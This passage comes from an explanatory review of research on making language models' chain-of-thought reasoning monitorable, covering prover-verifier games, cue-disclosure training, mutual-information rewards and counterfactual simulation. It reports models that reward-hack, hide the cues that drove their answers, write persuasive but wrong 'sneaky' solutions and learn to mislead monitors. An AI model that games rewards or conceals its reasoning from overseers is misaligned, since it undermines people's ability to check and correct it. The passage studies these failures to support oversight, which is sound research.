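$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer suits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0\end{cases}$$

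Suppose solution D is written so confidently that its $V'$ is 0.6. A sneaky prover earns 0.6 for it and a helpful one earns −0.6. A solution that the verifier rates below average earns −1 in either role, so a helpful prover loses reward even for a correct answer if its working is unconvincing. The verifier learns from the sneaky prover's persuasive mistakes.

The contractors took no part in the training, so the team could use their judgements to test whether people can also check text that a small model can check. Over successive rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and much more often correct. The contractors also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, although that result comes from a pilot study the team describes as potentially flawed.

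The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a gap known as the legibility tax. The method also depended on the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and when the two had equal compute, the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow.

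These results all come from GSM8K, so it is unknown whether the effect carries over to harder subjects. The labels depend on the final answer, so solution C also counts as correct in the game.

### Training models to disclose a cue

Readable reasoning can still leave out what determined the answer. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by fine-tuning a model before reinforcement learning. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions with cues pointing to wrong answers, such as a professor's opinion. When a cue changed the answer but the reasoning did not mention it, Claude Sonnet 4 edited the reasoning to mention the cue. They then fine-tuned Llama on the edited text, using only two kinds of cue.

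They then ran GRPO with a faulty reward that paid for the wrong answer whenever a cue pointed to it. All seven kinds of cue appeared in this stage. If a cue determines the answer in a share $c$ of responses, and the model mentions it in a share $v$ of those, the rate of undetected hacks is

$$U = c\,(1 - v)$$

Every model learned to almost always follow the cues, so the differences come from $v$. The table gives averages for the five cues not used in fine-tuning.

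| Preparation | Mentions the cue, before RL | Mentions the cue, after RL | Undetected hacks, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Training to mention cues | 43% | 94% | 6% |

The reward never depended on mentioning the cue. Turpin and colleagues think a model that already tends to discuss cues learns the hack more easily by reasoning about it openly. In a further run, they left three of the five cues out of reinforcement learning as well. The rate of undetected hacks was then 15%, compared with 63% without preparation.

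The disclosures became less useful during training because the model began to mention a cue almost every time. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for influenced and uninfluenced answers, peaked at 77% and then fell to 57% (chance is 50%). Constant disclosure was accurate in this environment, where a cue nearly always determined the answer, but in ordinary use it would give a monitor too many false alarms.

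Fu, Li and colleagues (October 2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, make disclosure part of the reward. A language model judges from the final answer alone whether a targeted behaviour occurred. In a separate call, it judges from the chain of thought alone whether the text commits to the behaviour and attributes it to something in the prompt. For example, the prompt for the pen-pricing program might include a note that the tests cover only 12 pens and a request for the quickest way to pass.

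| Program | Chain of thought | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns 8 | Attributes the shortcut to the prompt | +4 | +1.63 |
| Always returns 8 | Does not mention the shortcut | −2 | −0.82 |
| Prices any number | Announces the shortcut | −2 | −0.82 |
| Prices any number | Describes the method | 0 | 0 |

A policy now loses reward if it takes the shortcut without saying so, which corrects the fault in rewards that penalise any mention of cheating. But it gets more reward for cheating openly than for writing an honest program. A policy that always takes the shortcut and discloses it with probability $q$ receives an average reward of $6q - 2$, which is above zero whenever $q$ exceeds a third. The reward can therefore teach a policy to take the shortcut as well as to disclose it. A policy also gets the full 4 points if it blames the prompt for something it would have done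 anyway.

The same study improves the measurement of such disclosures. The detection rate of 0.6 in the earlier example of a planted hint assumed that the monitor's successes all fell on answers the hint had caused. Fu and colleagues add the opposite assumption, which gives a lower bound from the same figures:

$$\frac{\text{TPR} + R - 1}{R} = \frac{0.5 + 0.83 - 1}{0.83} \approx 0.4$$

They trained three models with 4 to 24 billion parameters and tested each with three monitors. Scores based on either bound rose for all nine model-monitor pairs, but very unevenly. With the same monitor, the lower-bound score rose from 36.6 to 61.6 for Mistral Small 3.2 and from 68.3 to 68.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. The test tasks came from a separate benchmark but involved the same broad kinds of influence as the training: extra evidence, suggested answers, pressure to underperform and incentives to deceive. The team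 did not test models instructed to conceal their reasons.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts behaviour

Disclosure rewards require somebody to specify the behaviour in advance. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, which first appeared in February, avoid this. They reward a chain of thought for making its own output likelier than the other chains of thought in the group do:

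$$\hat I_i = \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid z_i, x) - \log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_\theta(o_i \mid z_k, x)$$

Here $o_i$ is the output, $z_i$ is the reasoning before it, and $K$ is the number of responses. The expression estimates mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

Suppose each solution to the pen problem gives its own answer a probability of 1. Averaged over the four chains of thought, £8 has a probability of 0.75 and £24 has 0.25. A, B and C each get log(1/0.75), or 0.29, and D gets 1.39 because its answer is rarer. The measure doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so the team scales it, caps it and adds it to the reward for the task.

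High mutual information is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring. For example, a chain of thought could reveal a program's structure and variable names without revealing that the program always returns 8.

The team trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on three tasks with loopholes. In programming, a program could pass by handling only two visible tests. In mathematics, any negative number counted as a correct answer to a hard problem. In formalisation, a formal statement of a theorem earned reward for compiling even if it was meaningless. When the reward included a monitor's verdict, the models learned to mislead the monitor on all three tasks. When the team added the mutual-information reward, hacking disappeared during training in programming, never emerged in mathematics, and became less common but did not stop in formalisation. Each model faced only the loophole it had trained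 with, so these results do not show that the effect carries over to new loopholes.

An obvious way to exploit this reward is to copy the answer into the reasoning. To provoke this, Anwar and colleagues told gpt-oss-120b that the evaluator rewarded predictable answers. After training, 55% of its chains of thought contained at least two copies of the answer, compared with 4% under an ordinary prompt, and the information estimate was about a quarter higher. They regard the difference as too small to matter and found explicit attempts to game the reward in only about 1% of responses, although training lasted just 500 steps.

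Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, reward two related properties. One is causal importance: they cut the reasoning off at successive points and measure how much the probability of the final answer changes. The other is sufficiency (SR), which is 1 if a second model gives the same answer from the reasoning whether or not it sees the question, and 0 otherwise. "4 groups at £2 each" passes this test, while "apply proportional reasoning" does not. The training reward is

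$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\text{SR}$$

or the same formula with causal importance in place of SR. With a weight of 1, each addition raised its own measure and generally the other one too, with accuracy similar to training on outcomes alone. A policy could raise SR just by repeating the question, but gains remained after the team removed paraphrases of the question from the reasoning.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turn the test of predicting answers to changed questions into a training signal:

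$$F = \mathbf{1}\left[g(x, r, y, x') = y'\right]$$

A second model, $g$, takes the question $x$, the reasoning $r$ and the answer $y$, and predicts the answer to a changed question $x'$. The reasoning passes if the prediction matches $y'$, the trained model's actual answer to $x'$. In the main experiments, the changed question is the original without its planted cue. The reasoning therefore has to mention the cue if the cue changed the answer, and must not attribute the answer to the cue if it didn't. When reasoning fails, the model rewrites it until it passes. Training then makes the rewritten text more likely and the original less likely.

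With gpt-oss-120b, the monitor's G-mean (the square root of the g-mean² score used earlier) rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On questions about logical entailment, the monitor detected 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with a false alarm rate under 3%. The rate could not have been that low if the model had simply learned to say it was influenced whether or not it was.

The improvement carried over to cues not seen in training, where G-mean reached 81%. Reinforcement learning on the same signal without rewriting reached about 67% and made the reasoning longer. In an experiment with a Qwen3 model, the method raised G-mean from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one.

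Prediction accuracy improved by about 2 points on more general changes, such as asking about "least" instead of "most". On two of the four datasets, that gain came from more consistent answers, not better reasoning. Training on planted cues did not help with general changes, or vice versa.

### Should developers grade reasoning at all?

The case for leaving reasoning ungraded is partly that a grader sees only the text, not the computation behind it. This applies fully to language rewards and the prover-verifier game, but less to Hase and Potts's method, which checks the text against what the model does when the question changes. Under that method, a false account can lose reward, but only if it leads to a wrong prediction about the model's answer to one of the changed questions.

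The next premise is that changing the text is often the easiest way to raise a grader's score. Baker and colleagues demonstrated this with a monitor that penalised visible signs of cheating. In Anwar and colleagues' mathematics experiments, adding such a monitor to the reward raised a judge's rating of how completely the reasoning explained the answer from 2.1 to 3.3 out of 4, but the monitor became less accurate. With the mutual-information reward, the rating was also 3.3 and the monitor stayed accurate. Reasoning can therefore look more complete as it becomes more misleading. However, the premise depends on omissions increasing the reward, and disclosure rewards make omissions reduce it. Turpin and colleagues, who favour training for disclosure, also advise against penalising what a monitor finds.

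Opponents add that a monitor used in training stops being an independent check. Fu and colleagues partly address this objection by testing with monitors that had not supplied the reward, but those were also language models and may share the training monitor's blind spots. Of the methods described here, only the prover-verifier game has been tested on people. Even Kirchner and colleagues warn that pressure on the chain of thought could encourage a model to hide its intentions.

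The most disputed premise is that reasoning stays informative if nobody grades it. Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks with outcome rewards alone. The reasoning's causal importance fell on 19 tasks and its sufficiency on 17. On tasks where both ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about 5 points better on average, so the reasoning apparently contributed little. Reasoning became misleading in two of Anwar and colleagues' three environments with only the task reward, and in Yan and Hewitt's experiments with wrong rewards. These studies mostly used small models, and some of the loopholes were planted. In OpenAI's two large training runs, monitorability changed little after an early rise. Ungraded reasoning is clearly misleading in some settings, but the evidence that it deteriorates in the largest models is weaker.

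Developers who train for transparency have to show that it also works for behaviour nobody has labelled, since they have less need to read about behaviour they can already identify. So far the gains extend to similar cues and new datasets, but barely to cues that argue against an answer. The gains also have to last. Disclosure survived reinforcement learning in Turpin and colleagues' experiment, where mentioning a cue carried no penalty. When a monitor penalised signs of hacking, Anwar and colleagues preserved informative reasoning only while they also rewarded it. Developers who use any of these rewards would be wise to keep some behaviours and monitors out of training, so they can test whether the reasoning has really become more honest.

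### Grading only the explanation

A compromise is to leave the chain of thought ungraded and grade a separate explanation written for the reader. DeepSeek partly did this with R1. Its helpfulness reward model graded only the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning, but its safety reward model graded the chain of thought too.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest going further by using one model to reason freely and a second to turn its reasoning into a clear proof. This might also reduce the legibility tax, because the first model would not have to be clear while solving problems. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tested the idea by training a translator on the solutions of a fixed solver. The translated solutions were easier to follow in a qualitative assessment, and accuracy did not fall. Measuring the benefit to human readers remains future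 work.

When the same model writes both the reasoning and the explanation, training pressure on the explanation can also change the reasoning. Using a separate translator and keeping the solver fixed prevents this, but the translator might produce a clear and correct explanation that differs from what the solver did. Given solution C, it could write out the steps of solution A, and the reader would never learn that the solver had made two mistakes. The decoupled game is designed to favour translations that are faithful as well as checkable, but even a faithful translation covers only the solution it receives. A reader can use it to check the price of 12 pens, but a monitor looking for misconduct would still need the original reasoning.
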